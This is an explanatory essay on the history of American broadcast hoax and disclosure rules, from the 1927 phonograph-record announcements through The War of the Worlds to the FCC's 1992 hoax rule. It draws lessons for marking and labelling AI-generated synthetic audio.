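# What broadcast hoax and disclosure rules teach about marking and labelling synthetic audio

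## Why broadcasters answer for what they air

Broadcast hoax and disclosure rules are the laws, regulations and industry codes that forbid radio and television stations to pass off recorded, staged, sponsored or false material as something else. The oldest American ones date from 1927. Regulators have since used such rules against disc jockeys who faked crimes on air, stations that hid who was paying for a programme, and entertainment shows that played the tones of the emergency alert system.

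Synthetic audio is sound, mainly speech, that artificial intelligence (AI) generates or substantially alters. Almost anyone can now use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person, to fake a statement by a mayor or a newsreader, and lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure of where such audio came from. Radio has dealt with convincing fakes for about a century, so its rules are a natural place to look for what works. However, those rules developed around companies that, unlike most, need the government's permission to operate.

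### The licence

By the mid-1920s, the earlier American wireless laws had broken down and stations were interfering with one another. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Radio Act of 1927* describes the period as chaos. Congress responded with the *Radio Act of 1927*, which barred anyone from transmitting without a federal licence. A licence let its holder use a channel but not own it, and applicants first had to waive any claim to a frequency based on having used it before. Broadcasting licences ran for at most three years. The new Federal Radio Commission, whose five members the President appointed, was to grant or renew a licence if doing so served "public convenience, interest, or necessity".

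Congress kept this scheme in the Communications Act of 1934 and gave it to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still runs it. A licence term can now last eight years, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the US government's document service. The first applications in the next round of renewals, from radio stations, are due on 1 June 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations* (2026).

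In May 2026 the FCC's staff set out the traditional reason that stations owe the public something. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so the government has to pick one and shut out the others. The company it picks gets a valuable channel free (an auction of former television spectrum raised $19.8 billion in 2017) and owes service to its community in return. Newspapers and streaming services have no such duty, because the government does not have to shut anyone out for them to publish. Courts have accepted the same scarcity of frequencies as a reason to protect a broadcaster's speech less than a newspaper's.

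This is the regulator's own argument for its power, and its weakness is that Congress never defined the public interest. *Revisiting the Broadcast Public Interest Standard in Communications Law and Regulation*, published by Brookings, cites the complaint of Judge Henry Friendly, of the federal appeals court in New York, that an "arbitrary set of criteria" served whatever case was at hand. The 1927 statute that let the regulator refuse a licence also denied it any power of censorship, and that tension has remained in American broadcast law ever since. The FCC may not vet a programme before it airs, but it may ask afterwards whether the station should keep its channel.

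In Britain, the BBC has operated under a royal charter since 1927, while commercial stations need licences, which the regulator Ofcom now issues. Ofcom also writes the programme code that applies to both, with some exceptions. In Australia, commercial stations hold licences under the Broadcasting Services Act 1992. Industry bodies draft most of the programme codes, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, registers them and investigates breaches.

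### One company answers

The licensee, the company that holds the licence, answers for everything its station airs, whether an employee, a guest or an outside producer made it. When the FCC proposed a rule on hoaxes in *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991), it observed that licensees are "ultimately responsible" for what their employees do and treated the point as long settled.

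The FCC's 1969 case *In Re Application of Star Stations* suggests that the agency cares little about who inside a company was to blame. A station had made a false report about a contest to hide that nobody had entered. The manager, Ronald Mercer, first swore that the fault was entirely his own, but at the hearing he said that the controlling shareholder, Don Burden, had told him to "go get some winners". The commissioners could not work out which account was true, and held the licensee responsible anyway.

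Bought-in programmes raise a harder problem, since the licensee may not know what is in them. Cosmopolitan, the owner of WHBI, an FM station in Newark, New Jersey, lost its licence renewal over this and appealed to the D.C. Circuit in *Cosmopolitan Broadcasting Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1978). It had sold over three quarters of WHBI's airtime to time brokers, who paid a flat fee for a slot and then filled it or resold it. One broker cut an early-morning show into five-minute pieces and sold them to whoever would buy. WHBI carried programmes in some 18 foreign languages, and neither Cosmopolitan's controlling owner, Donald Lewis, nor any of the regular paid staff understood any of those languages.

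Lewis did hire multilingual monitors to listen at random to at least 15% of the foreign-language output and record on a form the type of programme, the length of the commercials, and whether anyone had said anything obscene or slanderous. He described the system to the FCC in two letters and heard nothing back. The FCC later found the system inadequate because Lewis could not learn the substance of the programmes from the forms. The court agreed, endorsing the FCC's position that choosing programmes is a "non-delegable duty" and refusing to treat the FCC's silence as approval. WHBI had also promoted a lottery and run misleading advertisements. Cosmopolitan called many of its violations trivial, but the FCC treated them as evidence that nobody was in charge.

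Under the doctrine, a licensee need not pick every record, and the court accepted that it may delegate some day-to-day choices, but it must have a working way of knowing what goes out. This puts a burden on the company, but it means that neither a listener with a complaint nor the regulator needs to find out who made the programme.

### From reprimand to loss of the licence

In 1927 the regulator had few options. It could decline to renew a station's licence, or revoke it with thirty days' notice and a hearing if the station asked for one. Congress had also provided for fines of up to $500 for breaking a regulation and up to $5,000 for breaking the Act, but these required a conviction in court. The FCC has more options today, and its *Enforcement Overview* (2020) describes most of them.

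The FCC's mildest sanction is an admonition, a formal reprimand in which staff state what the station did and which rule it broke. The station pays nothing. An admonition usually closes the matter, but it stays on the station's record, and a repeat violation can bring a heavier sanction.

The next step is a forfeiture, the FCC's term for a fine. The FCC sends a notice of apparent liability, which sets out the alleged violation, and the station can pay, contest the notice or ignore it before any final order. The violation must usually be wilful or repeated, but "wilful" means only that the station meant to do the act, whether or not it meant to break a rule. Staff start from a base amount for common violations. They raise it for serious harm, a bad record or a company so large that the base amount would have little effect on it, and lower it for good-faith efforts to comply or inability to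 pay. The FCC's *Annual Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties To Reflect Inflation* (2025) sets the maximum for most broadcast violations at $62,829 for each violation or each day of a continuing one, up to $628,305 in total for a single continuing act. The 2025 figures still apply because a lapse in federal funding left the government without the October price data it needed to raise them, as the FCC explained in *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026).

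An FCC fine, called a forfeiture, is not binding by itself. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's fining procedure on that ground in June 2026, by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company can pay and appeal, or refuse and wait for the Department of Justice to sue. If the department sues, the company gets a fresh jury trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until a court orders payment, the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. More companies may now wait to be sued rather than pay.

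Many cases never get that far, because the two sides settle. In a consent decree, the company agrees to compliance duties, and often to a payment, and the FCC ends its investigation. The law firm Pillsbury, which publishes a monthly digest of FCC enforcement, reports a 2026 decree in which a licensee paid $41,000 and the FCC agreed to renew its licence. A settlement covers only earlier conduct, so later violations can still count against a station. In another case in the digest, a station's decree took effect on 1 April 2026, and the station missed a filing deadline on 10 April. FCC staff treated the lapse as a new violation and weighed it against the station's pending renewal.

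The FCC's most severe penalties are refusing to renew a station's licence and revoking it before it expires. At renewal, the FCC must find, among other things, that the station served the public interest during the term just ended. If it has doubts, it can renew for a shorter period, attach conditions, or send the application to a hearing, as it did in 2016 with a radio station whose dangerous contest had killed a contestant. To revoke a licence, the FCC must first order the company to show why it should keep the licence, then carry the burden of proof at a hearing.

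The FCC needs a specific rule before it can fine a station, which is the middle step of this ladder. In 1991 it fined KSHE $25,000 for a false distress signal, since Congress had banned those outright. The FCC complained in its 1991 proposal that for an ordinary hoax it could only reprimand the station or go after its licence. The 1992 hoax rule was meant to fill that gap.

The FCC's escalating penalties are also designed for licensees. If a person holds no FCC licence or other authorisation and has applied for none, the FCC must usually first send a warning, called a citation, and can propose a fine only if the conduct continues. It usually has just one year to act against such a person, whereas it can penalise a broadcaster until the current licence term ends. Congress has made exceptions, notably for callers who fake their caller ID number.

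### Four kinds of duty

The rules in the cases ahead ask four different things of a station.

A station must not air a harmful falsehood. The American hoax rule is the clearest example of this duty. Whether a station has broken it depends partly on what the station knew and what damage followed.

A station must sometimes say what it is airing, for instance that a voice is recorded or that a news bulletin is a dramatisation. Leaving out the notice is an offence even if nobody is harmed.

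If somebody pays a station to air material, the station must say who supplied it. Congress put this duty in the 1927 statute, which required the station to name the payer when the material aired.

A station must also keep certain signals for genuine use. The 1927 statute made it an offence to knowingly send a false distress signal, and similar rules now protect the tones that open an emergency alert.

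The duties differ in how much a station has to find out before it can comply. Deciding whether a report is false, and whether it could cause panic, can take judgment under time pressure. A station can find out whether material is recorded, or whether payment came with it, by asking. Checking for a reserved tone takes almost no inquiry, because anyone who knows the tone can hear whether it is in the programme.

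### How synthetic audio reaches a listener

Suppose somebody wants a fake recording of a mayor ordering an evacuation. A developer has trained a speech model on a large collection of recorded voices. The same company or another one has built a tool on top of the model, a website where a customer uploads a short voice sample, types a script and gets back a sound file. The user posts the file on a platform, which hosts and distributes what other people upload. A stranger downloads it, trims off the first few seconds and sends it to a neighbourhood chat group. Most people hear this re-shared copy.

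Some developers publish the model itself for anyone to download, which shortens the chain because users can run it at home without a tool company. If the chain includes a radio station, the licensee answers for airing the audio as usual. Otherwise nobody in the chain needs a broadcasting licence, and the people and companies involved may be in different countries and never have heard of one another. Cosmopolitan got into trouble for passing on other people's material without knowing what was in it, which platforms do routinely.

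Labelling and marking are two ways to attach a notice to a synthetic audio file, and they are often confused. A label is a notice that a person can perceive, whether spoken, written or shown as an icon. The announcement that a programme is a recording is a label, and nearly all broadcast disclosure duties are duties to label. Marking means putting a machine-readable signal in or with the file so that software can identify it as AI-generated. One form of marking is the watermark, a pattern in the sound itself that people cannot hear. Another is signed metadata, a record of the file's provenance (where it came from and how it was made or changed) with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering.

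A marking helps a listener only after a program detects it and turns it into a label. A spoken label needs no software, but the stranger who trimmed the mayor's recording may have cut it off. Marking suits the developer or toolmaker, who can mark every generated file without knowing what the customer wants it for, while labelling suits the user, who knows what the recording is for and can tell the audience. EU law divides the work in roughly this way, between the "provider" who develops a system and the "deployer" who uses it.

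A mark or label on synthetic audio doesn't show whether the words are true. A patient who has lost the ability to speak can talk honestly through a voice clone, and a genuine old recording can badly mislead people if someone puts a new date on it. A rule requiring marks or labels therefore belongs with the duty to say what the material is. The ban on harmful falsehoods, the duty to name whoever paid, and the protection of reserved signals are separate matters.

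The question for each of the four duties, then, is whether it would work if lawmakers placed it on a developer, a user or a platform, or whether it worked for radio and television only because one known company had a licence to lose.

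## Recorded sound and simulated news bulletins, 1927 to 1985

The first American rule against passing off one kind of audio as another concerned music. In August 1927, within five months of its first meeting, the Federal Radio Commission ordered stations to tell listeners when a number came from a record or a player piano. The Commission allowed recordings but objected to stations playing them without saying so, which it called "in effect a fraud upon the listening public" in General Order 16, printed in its *Second Annual Report* (1928). From 21 August, announcers had to identify each recorded number as they introduced it. Stations that did not could be prosecuted and face the $500 fine for breaking a regulation.

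### "This is a phonograph record"

Government officials had been steering stations towards live performance for years. The Department of Commerce, which licensed stations before the commission existed, opened a second wavelength in 1922 for powerful stations that played no records. Its secretary, Herbert Hoover, told a radio conference in 1924 that broadcasting "would die in 24 hours" if stations had only phonograph records to offer. Hoover thought the first listeners had tuned in out of curiosity but the audience now expected original music, speeches and religion. The musicians' union and the new networks, whose business was live entertainment, stood to gain from any rule that made records sound second-rate.

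In its *Third Annual Report* (1929), the Federal Radio Commission defended the rule by arguing that any broadcast tending to deceive listeners was against the public interest, and that deception was easiest in the few words before a record. The 1927 order had let stations word those announcements themselves, and announcers chose words that flattered the station. So in late 1928 the commission prescribed the wording in General Order 52. Announcers had to call every disc a "phonograph record", whatever was on it, and attribute piano rolls to a "mechanical piano player". They had to do this before every item, because people tuned in at different points in a programme and would miss a notice given only at the start.

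The commission was less strict about electrical transcriptions, which were discs made for stations and not for sale to the public. Several firms recorded complete programmes on them, with music, advertisements and sometimes the station's own call letters, and sent them by post. The commission also expected that American stations might record European programmes and air them a few hours later, when Americans were listening. It thought it improper to make stations call such material phonograph records, so each station could choose its own description as long as it was not misleading. The station had to keep a list of the phrases it used and provide it on request. A station that used misleading phrases could lose its licence at renewal.

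Stations had this freedom for about a year. General Order 78, issued on 5 December 1929 and printed in the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 1930* (1930), set the exact wording for announcing both kinds of disc. Before each ordinary record, the announcer had to say "This is a phonograph record", or the equivalent for a talking machine or graphophone record. Before and after each transcription, the announcer had to say "This program is an electrical transcription made exclusively for broadcast purposes." If a recording ran longer than fifteen minutes, the station had to repeat the statement, with its call letters, at least every fifteen minutes.

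A popular disc of the time held three or four minutes of music, so an hour of records needed fifteen or twenty of these announcements. They mainly burdened stations that could not afford an orchestra. The BDR's *The Story Behind Transcribed* describes how such stations leased libraries of transcriptions to fill the broadcast day, while networks used transcriptions to delay live shows for the West Coast.

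The rule also hurt the reputation of recorded programmes. In the early 1930s the trade magazine Broadcasting carried an article arguing that discs had earned their bad name around 1921, when both records and radio sounded poor, and that electrical recording had since fixed the problem. A listener who heard a warning before every disc had little reason to believe that the sound had improved. The commission insisted that the announcement implied no disapproval, but it did regard "excessive use" of records as against the public interest. It considered how much a station used them, for what purpose, and whether local performers were available.

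### From every record to almost none

By 1941 the FCC had loosened the rule and tied the number of announcements to length:

- For a recording of up to five minutes, the station made one announcement, immediately before it.
- For one of between five and thirty minutes, it made an announcement at the beginning and another at the end.
- For anything longer, it added an announcement at every thirty-minute interval, unless the recording was a single uninterrupted speech, play, symphony concert or opera.

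Background music, sound effects and theme tunes needed no notice. When announcing other recordings, the station had to use the correct term, "transcription" or "record", according to the *Radio Annual* (1941). It also had to log the type of recording and the time of the announcement, and keep the log for two years, so an inspector could check the log without having to listen to the broadcast. The FCC's *Rules Governing Radio Broadcast Services* (1949) had sections on mechanical records for AM, FM and television.

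The current rule dates from November 1972 and covers far less. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Broadcast of taped, filmed, or recorded material*, a station must announce a recording only when "time is of special significance" to the material or when the station makes "an affirmative attempt" to create the impression that events are happening as it broadcasts them. The station must make the announcement once, at the beginning, in any clear words that the public would understand, and television stations may put it on the screen. Recorded advertisements, promotions and public service announcements are exempt.

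The most likely reason for the change is that recordings had become normal. The 1927 order was based on the assumption that listeners would take music for a live performance unless told otherwise, which was fair when most stations boasted of their studio orchestras. After the Second World War, magnetic tape made recordings hard to tell from live sound, network stars began to record their shows in advance, and television began to show a great deal of film. Once listeners expected a recording, they learned nothing from the announcement, and only people whom a station had led to expect something live could still be misled.

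The FCC kept the duty for those cases but seldom enforced it. In January 2020 Salem Media Group, a radio company based in California, agreed to pay $50,000 and follow a three-year compliance plan after admitting that it had aired recorded programmes as live. Listeners had gone on hearing reruns of a call-in show for months after its host died, with no notice that they were reruns. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2020) called this the first public enforcement of the rule in recent years, and Broadcast Law Blog (2020) suggested that many broadcasters may have forgotten the rule or never heard of it.

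In the second case, that December, a broadcaster agreed to pay $125,000 to settle several matters, including problems with a transmission tower and with how it ran contests. The FCC found that the station had also played recorded contest call-ins as though they were live, according to Broadcast Law Blog. The decree covers all the violations together, so it doesn't show what the recorded calls alone would have cost.

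In both cases the pretence mattered because the programme depended on people phoning in. A listener who mistakes a recorded song for a live performance loses very little, but one who thinks a recorded call-in show or contest is live may try to take part.

The 1972 rule lacks one protection that the commission thought essential in 1928, because a notice at the beginning doesn't reach people who tune in later.

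### Four announcements and a Martian landing

The most famous case of listeners mistaking a broadcast for something else involved no recording. On 30 October 1938 the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) aired a radio play of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, performed live by Orson Welles and the Mercury Theatre company. Howard Koch's script began as an evening of dance music that news flashes kept interrupting. The flashes reported that a professor had seen gas explosions on Mars and that a meteor had killed 1,500 people near Princeton, New Jersey. In the story, the meteor was a metal cylinder carrying Martians armed with death rays.

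The *War of the Worlds newspaper accounts* from 1938 note that the play copied the technique radio used to report real events, and that a war scare in Europe had recently led stations to interrupt their programmes repeatedly. Over those weeks, listeners had learned that an interruption meant serious news.

No rule required CBS to identify the broadcast as a play, but it did so four times. The first announcement, at eight o'clock, named the network, Welles, the Mercury Theatre and "The War of the Worlds" by H. G. Wells. Anyone who knew the book or the theatre company could tell from this that the programme was a play, though the announcer did not say that the events were invented. Newspapers had also listed the programme as a play. The second announcement came at the station break, around forty minutes into the hour, the third just after the break, and the last at the end. According to the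 National Archives magazine Prologue (2003), the actors had described the Martians landing in New Jersey and devastating the state before the break.

Someone who tuned in to *The War of the Worlds* at five past eight could have heard more than half an hour of the invasion without any disclaimer. The FCC's 1941 rule on recordings had the same gap, because it exempted a continuous play from the announcement at thirty minutes. The FCC's 1992 hoax rule also dealt with how often to repeat a disclaimer, and the EU's approach to synthetic audio includes a repeated spoken disclaimer.

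### How many people panicked

The next day's newspapers described a national panic. The Washington Post wrote of "hysterical pandemonium" gripping the capital and the country for an hour. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, was the main author of the standard study of the event, *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). His work grew out of the Princeton Radio Project, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded because its staff wanted to know what radio did for listeners as well as what it sold them. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *War of the Worlds*, the broadcast made those questions seem more urgent.

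Cantril relied on a national poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast, a smaller survey for CBS, and long interviews with 135 people. From the poll and other audience figures, he estimated that about six million people heard the play. By his estimate, some 1.7 million of them took it for news, and about 1.2 million of those were frightened or disturbed. Other estimates of the audience are higher, such as the nine to twelve million given in Prologue.

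The CBS survey bears most directly on disclosure. About 42% of respondents had tuned in late, and more than half of these latecomers thought they were listening to news, compared with about one in five of those who heard the beginning. This fits the commission's 1928 argument about a transient audience, though people who had been fooled also had a reason to say they had missed the start.

According to the interviews, some frightened listeners changed stations or looked up the programme in the newspaper, and calmed down. Others looked for evidence and took whatever they saw as confirmation. One saw a street full of cars and concluded that everybody was fleeing, while another saw an empty street and supposed that the Martians had cut off the traffic. Cantril also found that better-educated listeners were less likely to take the play for news.

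Later historians have mostly disputed the idea of a mass panic. W. Joseph Campbell, a media historian, argues that most listeners recognised the broadcast as a clever Halloween play, and that being frightened or disturbed by it is not the same as hysteria. Cantril's figure of 1.2 million covers everyone from people who fled their homes to people who felt uneasy for a few minutes. Most of the 135 interviewees lived in New Jersey, and Cantril's team had sought out more than a hundred of them because the broadcast had upset them. The interviews can therefore show how frightened listeners reasoned, but not how many listeners were frightened.

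The size of the audience is also in doubt. The ratings firm C. E. Hooper was telephoning households that evening, and only about 2% of the people it reached reported listening to the play. Much of the country was tuned to a popular comedy show on a rival network. A. Brad Schwartz's book *Broadcast Hysteria* draws on nearly 2,000 surviving letters to the FCC, CBS, Welles and a producer. According to *Fake News and False Memories*, Reason's review of the book, Schwartz blames careless newspaper reporting for the legend and Cantril's study for keeping it alive.

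The evidence suggests that four announcements and a newspaper listing did not stop a sizeable number of people from believing the play was real, and that some of them were badly scared. But the nationwide panic reported in the headlines did not happen, and a lawmaker who believed them would have based a rule on a false account.

### Why the FCC made no rule

The FCC considered the broadcast for about five weeks. It obtained the script and a recording from CBS and received letters on both sides, many of them defending Welles. In December 1938 it announced that it would take no action. It regretted that the programme had alarmed people, but thought that CBS had taken sufficient steps and that a repetition was unlikely.

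The FCC had good reason for caution, since a rule on how playwrights could use news bulletins would have come close to violating the ban on censorship. Levine (2000), in *A History and Analysis of the Federal Communications Commission's Response*, traces the same difficulty through the following decades, as the FCC tried to stop harmful hoaxes without discouraging imaginative radio.

The FCC could also rely on promises. CBS promised not to use simulated news within a drama in circumstances where it could immediately alarm a number of listeners. In November the FCC's chairman, Frank McNinch, had met the heads of the national networks, and they had agreed that dramatic programmes should use the words "flash" and "bulletin" only with great care. These promises were informal, and the FCC could not have fined anyone for breaking them. But only three companies ran the national networks. Their executives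 could all meet together, and all three companies depended on stations with federal licences.

### The industry's own code

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade body, turned promises of this kind into written standards. It had adopted a short code of ethics in 1929 and a fuller one in 1939. It revised the radio code several times after the war and added a separate television code in 1952.

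The codes told stations to use sounds and expressions that audiences associated with news, such as "bulletin" and "flash", only for real news. The television code also barred drama that simulated news or special events in a way that might mislead or alarm viewers. The first provision is easier to apply, because a producer can search a script for the word "bulletin" but has to guess whether a scene will cause alarm.

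Stations joined voluntarily and paid a subscription. Subscribing television stations could display the Seal of Good Practice on screen, and the NAB could withdraw it if they broke the code. From 1961 a full-time office, the Code Authority, monitored programmes and advertisements, answered questions from producers and advertisers, and tried to settle problems before broadcast. Most television stations subscribed, including those owned by the networks, but many radio stations never did and so were not bound by the codes.

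Losing the seal was a mild punishment, since probably few viewers chose a channel by it. The codes worked mainly because the networks wanted them to. A network that accepted the standards applied them to programmes that reached hundreds of stations. Members could also point to the codes when a congressional committee asked why the government should not regulate programmes itself. A company that cared about neither the seal nor this defence against regulation could leave.

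The codes ended because of their advertising provisions, which limited how many minutes of each hour a station could sell and how many products could share a short commercial. In 1979 the Department of Justice sued the NAB under antitrust law, arguing that the limits made advertising time artificially scarce and so more expensive. In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene of the federal court in Washington held that one of the limits, a ban on promoting two or more products in a commercial shorter than sixty seconds, was unlawful on its face. The NAB suspended its advertising rules and settled the case later that year. In January 1983 it abolished the codes, including the programme standards that the government had not challenged.

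Competition law therefore removed the only written American standard on simulated bulletins, although no broadcaster or viewer had asked for its removal. The networks still had their own standards departments, but radio stations outside the networks could now use the sound of news however they liked, subject only to any remaining FCC policies.

### Scare announcements

One of those policies concerned "scare announcements", false or misleading alarms that a station might broadcast to get attention. The policy was not a regulation, so the FCC could not fine a station for ignoring it.

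The FCC dropped the policy in 1985, in the fourth of a series of orders, known to its staff as the "underbrush" orders, that removed broadcast requirements it considered unnecessary. Looking back on the repeal, the FCC (1992) stressed that it had kept other policies that could apply to a hoax, above all its policy against staging or distorting the news. That policy grew out of disputes over television journalism, including the CBS documentaries *Hunger in America* in 1969 and *The Selling of the Pentagon* in 1971. In distortion cases, the FCC has generally wanted evidence from outside the broadcast, such as testimony from an insider, that the licensee meant to mislead. The policy is poorly suited to a disc jockey's prank, where nobody disputes that the story was invented and the question is whether the station should have aired it.

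The 1985 order also said, as the FCC recalled in 1991, that a station airing a program like *The War of the Worlds* (1938) without announcements that the story was fiction might breach both the FCC's policy against distortion and the general duty to serve the public interest. So by 1985 the FCC expected stations to announce that such programs were fiction, though no regulation required it.

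## The American hoax rule of 1992

In May 1992, seven years after dropping its policy on scare announcements, the FCC voted for a rule against hoaxes. By then radio stations had invented a kidnapping, a hostage-taking, a volcanic eruption, a murder, a shooting and a nuclear attack. In all but one of these cases the FCC could only reprimand the station or take away its licence.

### Two stations that lost their licences

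In January 1974 a disc jockey at KIKX in Tucson, Arizona, needed several days off to move his family there. The managers decided to have him "disappear" and run a contest around his return. On Saturday 19 January KIKX's newscasts reported that he had been kidnapped. Listeners phoned the station and the police, and the police told the station to "knock it off".

Jones (1980) recounts the next few days in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anne P. Jones*. The general manager, Forsythe, was not at the station that Saturday. An engineer reached him but did not mention the police, so Forsythe let it continue, provided staff stopped saying "kidnapped" and kept the stunt out of the news. The owner, John Walton, was out of town. He heard on Monday of some trouble involving the police and that Forsythe had it under control. On Tuesday Forsythe learned that the FCC was going to investigate. Walton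 consulted a lawyer and ended the stunt at eight on Wednesday morning, and both men apologised on air.

The FCC refused to renew the licence, and in December 1980 it refused to reconsider. Jones, joined by Commissioner James Quello, called this an overreaction to about four days of poor supervision, which Walton had since tightened. In 1991 the FCC described the case more harshly, writing that the licensee had refused to call off the hoax when the police asked and had broadcast a rebuttal when a local television station exposed it. Unlike the FCC, Jones judged the company by what Walton and Forsythe knew, not by what its staff did. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1982, and KIKX closed that July.

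WMJX in Miami lost its licence too, and went off the air in February 1981. In 1975 it had run fake news stories to promote a contest, which broke the FCC's policy against staging news. It had also billed advertisers for commercials that never aired, so the case doesn't show whether WMJX would have lost its licence for the fake stories alone.

### Five hoaxes around 1990

The FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992), the order that adopted the rule, lists the more recent cases. KSLX, in Arizona, falsely reported that hostage-takers had seized the station, and FCC staff admonished it in October 1989. WCCC, in Connecticut, reported a volcanic eruption nearby and was admonished in July 1990. At WALE in Providence, Rhode Island, an announcer said that another host had been "shot in the head", and police officers rushed to the scene. The staff admonished WALE even though its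 managers had acted promptly against those responsible.

KROQ, a rock station in the Los Angeles area, broadcast the hoax that cost the police the most. On 13 June 1990 its morning presenters, Kevin Ryder and Gene "Bean" Baxter, ran a segment called "Confess Your Crime", in which listeners phoned in to admit things they had done. One anonymous caller confessed to killing his girlfriend. The caller was really the presenters' friend Doug Roberts, who worked at a radio station in Arizona.

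Sheriff's detectives searched for the killer for ten months. The television programme *Unsolved Mysteries* broadcast the confession, which brought in about 400 leads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Formulates Rule on Hoaxes*, a detective acting on an anonymous tip discovered that the presenters had arranged the call. By then KROQ had also hired Roberts. Infinity Broadcasting, which owned the station, suspended all three men for five days without pay. It also made them do 149 hours of community service and repay the $12,170 the investigation had cost.

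In its letter to the station, *Inquiry into Broadcast of Hoax Murder Confession over Station KROQ-FM, Pasadena California* (1991), the FCC found that the presenters had improvised the hoax and hidden the truth from their managers, who had no reason to suspect it. Infinity had supervised its staff adequately, acted quickly once it knew, and agreed to pay for a pamphlet on false broadcasts for radio and television stations across the country. The FCC still admonished it, because a licensee is responsible for its employees and can't undo a violation by making amends.

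KSHE in St. Louis paid far more for a much shorter stunt. On 29 January 1991, about two weeks into the Persian Gulf War, the disc jockey John Ulett announced that the United States was under nuclear attack, over a tone like the one that opened official emergency broadcasts. The station said that its managers had known nothing about it, and it suspended Ulett for a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Fine* (1991). The FCC fined the station $25,000, then the most it could charge for a single violation.

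At both KROQ and KSHE, presenters had acted without their managers' knowledge, but only KSHE had aired the alert tone. The FCC (2013) later confirmed that it had fined KSHE under the ban on false distress signals. No such ban covered KROQ's false murder confession.

### The missing fine

The admonition carried no direct penalty for KROQ, whereas KIKX had gone off the air after losing its licence. The FCC was receiving about a dozen reports of radio hoaxes a year but usually could not fine the station, because its standards against staged news and harmful hoaxes were policies rather than rules.

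The FCC proposed a rule in November 1991, weeks before it admonished KROQ. Quello, who had thought the KIKX penalty excessive, welcomed the proposal. He saw no public benefit in a broadcast that did nothing but scare people "for the mere thrill of it". He also warned that the rule must not prevent programmes like Orson Welles's *The War of the Worlds*.

The law firm Haley, Bader & Potts suggested that the FCC write another policy instead of a rule. The FCC replied that a policy would leave it with the same two penalties.

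### What the rule forbids

The rule's text has hardly changed since 1992. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Broadcast hoaxes* (2024) prohibits a station from broadcasting false information about a crime or a catastrophe only if the licensee knows the information is false, it is foreseeable that the broadcast will cause substantial public harm, and the broadcast directly causes such harm.

Under the rule, a crime is any act or omission that the law can punish, and a catastrophe is a disaster, or an imminent one, "involving violent or sudden event affecting the public". The FCC's draft would have covered any material a station knew to be false. The FCC limited the final rule to crimes and catastrophes because false reports of them had caused nearly all the public concern.

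The limit excludes many false broadcasts. The FCC gave the example of a station that announced on April Fool's Day that the city's football team had traded one of its stars. Fans were upset, but the FCC did not want to punish the station. A false report that a polling place had closed early would probably also fall outside the rule, because it describes neither a crime nor a disaster.

In explaining the rule's knowledge test, the FCC wrote that it would hold licensees accountable for their employees' actions, and that this would push them to warn and supervise their staff. This suggests that a presenter's knowledge counts as the company's. The broadcast lawyer Gregg Skall reads the test that way in Mondaq's *Fake News Hoaxes Can Backfire on Radio Stations*, which describes it as whether the broadcaster "or its employees" knew. Several broadcasters wanted prompt corrective action to count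 in a station's favour. The FCC agreed to consider it when choosing a penalty, and said it might sometimes impose none, but would not consider it when deciding whether the station had broken the rule.

Knowledge here means actual knowledge. The rule does not cover a producer who ought to have checked a story and didn't.

### Harm that a station could expect

Harm is foreseeable if the licensee could have expected it "with a significant degree of certainty". The FCC presumes that the public behaves rationally and allows stations to do the same. A station is therefore not responsible for listeners who react in ways nobody could have predicted.

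The content of the broadcast matters most, and a station is less likely to break the rule if its story is hard to believe. In its proposal, the FCC mentioned a report of a giant gorilla climbing the Empire State Building and a real hoax in which an excited announcer said that amoebas were invading a city.

The WCCC volcano hoax shows how hard this test can be to apply. Connecticut has no active volcanoes, so a station could argue that a rational listener would not have believed the report. But the FCC listed it among the hoaxes that had alarmed the public and diverted emergency services, so some people took it seriously. The FCC did not explain whether those people were irrational or whether their reaction showed that the harm was foreseeable.

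The 1991 draft said that a date such as April Fool's Day or Halloween might show that harm was unforeseeable. In the final order, the FCC kept timing as one possible factor but said it would not excuse a very realistic hoax simply because it aired on April Fool's Day. An inquiry the FCC had opened weeks before the vote, into an April Fool's stunt by a station in Norfolk, Virginia, may have influenced the change. The change makes sense because a listener who hears that gas is about to explode nearby is unlikely to stop and think about the date.

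### Harm that actually happens

The harm has to begin during the broadcast or shortly afterwards. It can be damage to property or to the health or safety of the general public, or the diversion of police or other emergency services from their duties. Fright alone and damage to a person's reputation do not count.

Broadcasters asked how much harm counted as "substantial". The FCC declined to set a figure and said it would judge each case on its facts. Widespread disorder would probably qualify, as would a false danger that diverted local police. A few questions to the police or complaints to the station probably would not.

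In 1991 the FCC asked whether the threat of harm should be enough, since a "grossly irresponsible broadcast" might cause little damage through luck. In 1992 it decided to require actual injury. This made the rule easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, but it means that if two stations air the same hoax, only the one whose listeners panic breaks the rule.

KSHE might have escaped a fine under the 1992 rule, because the FCC would have had to prove that the broadcast hurt people, damaged property or diverted emergency services. The FCC had fined the station under the ban on false distress signals, which required no such proof, and said that the stunt could have caused widespread panic.

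### Fiction with a disclaimer

Drama contains false information, and CBS, NBC and National Public Radio wanted the FCC to exempt it altogether. Instead, the FCC adopted a presumption that a programme poses no foreseeable harm if its disclaimer clearly describes it as fiction and is presented in a way that is reasonable in the circumstances.

In a footnote to the order, the FCC gave an example of reasonable disclaimers, which would air at the beginning and end of the programme and at least every fifteen minutes during it. The regulation does not include these numbers, so a station could try to show that a different arrangement was reasonable. Stations do not have to announce that a programme is fiction. A disclaimer matters only when the programme would otherwise break the rule, and a play that nobody could reasonably take for a news report needs none.

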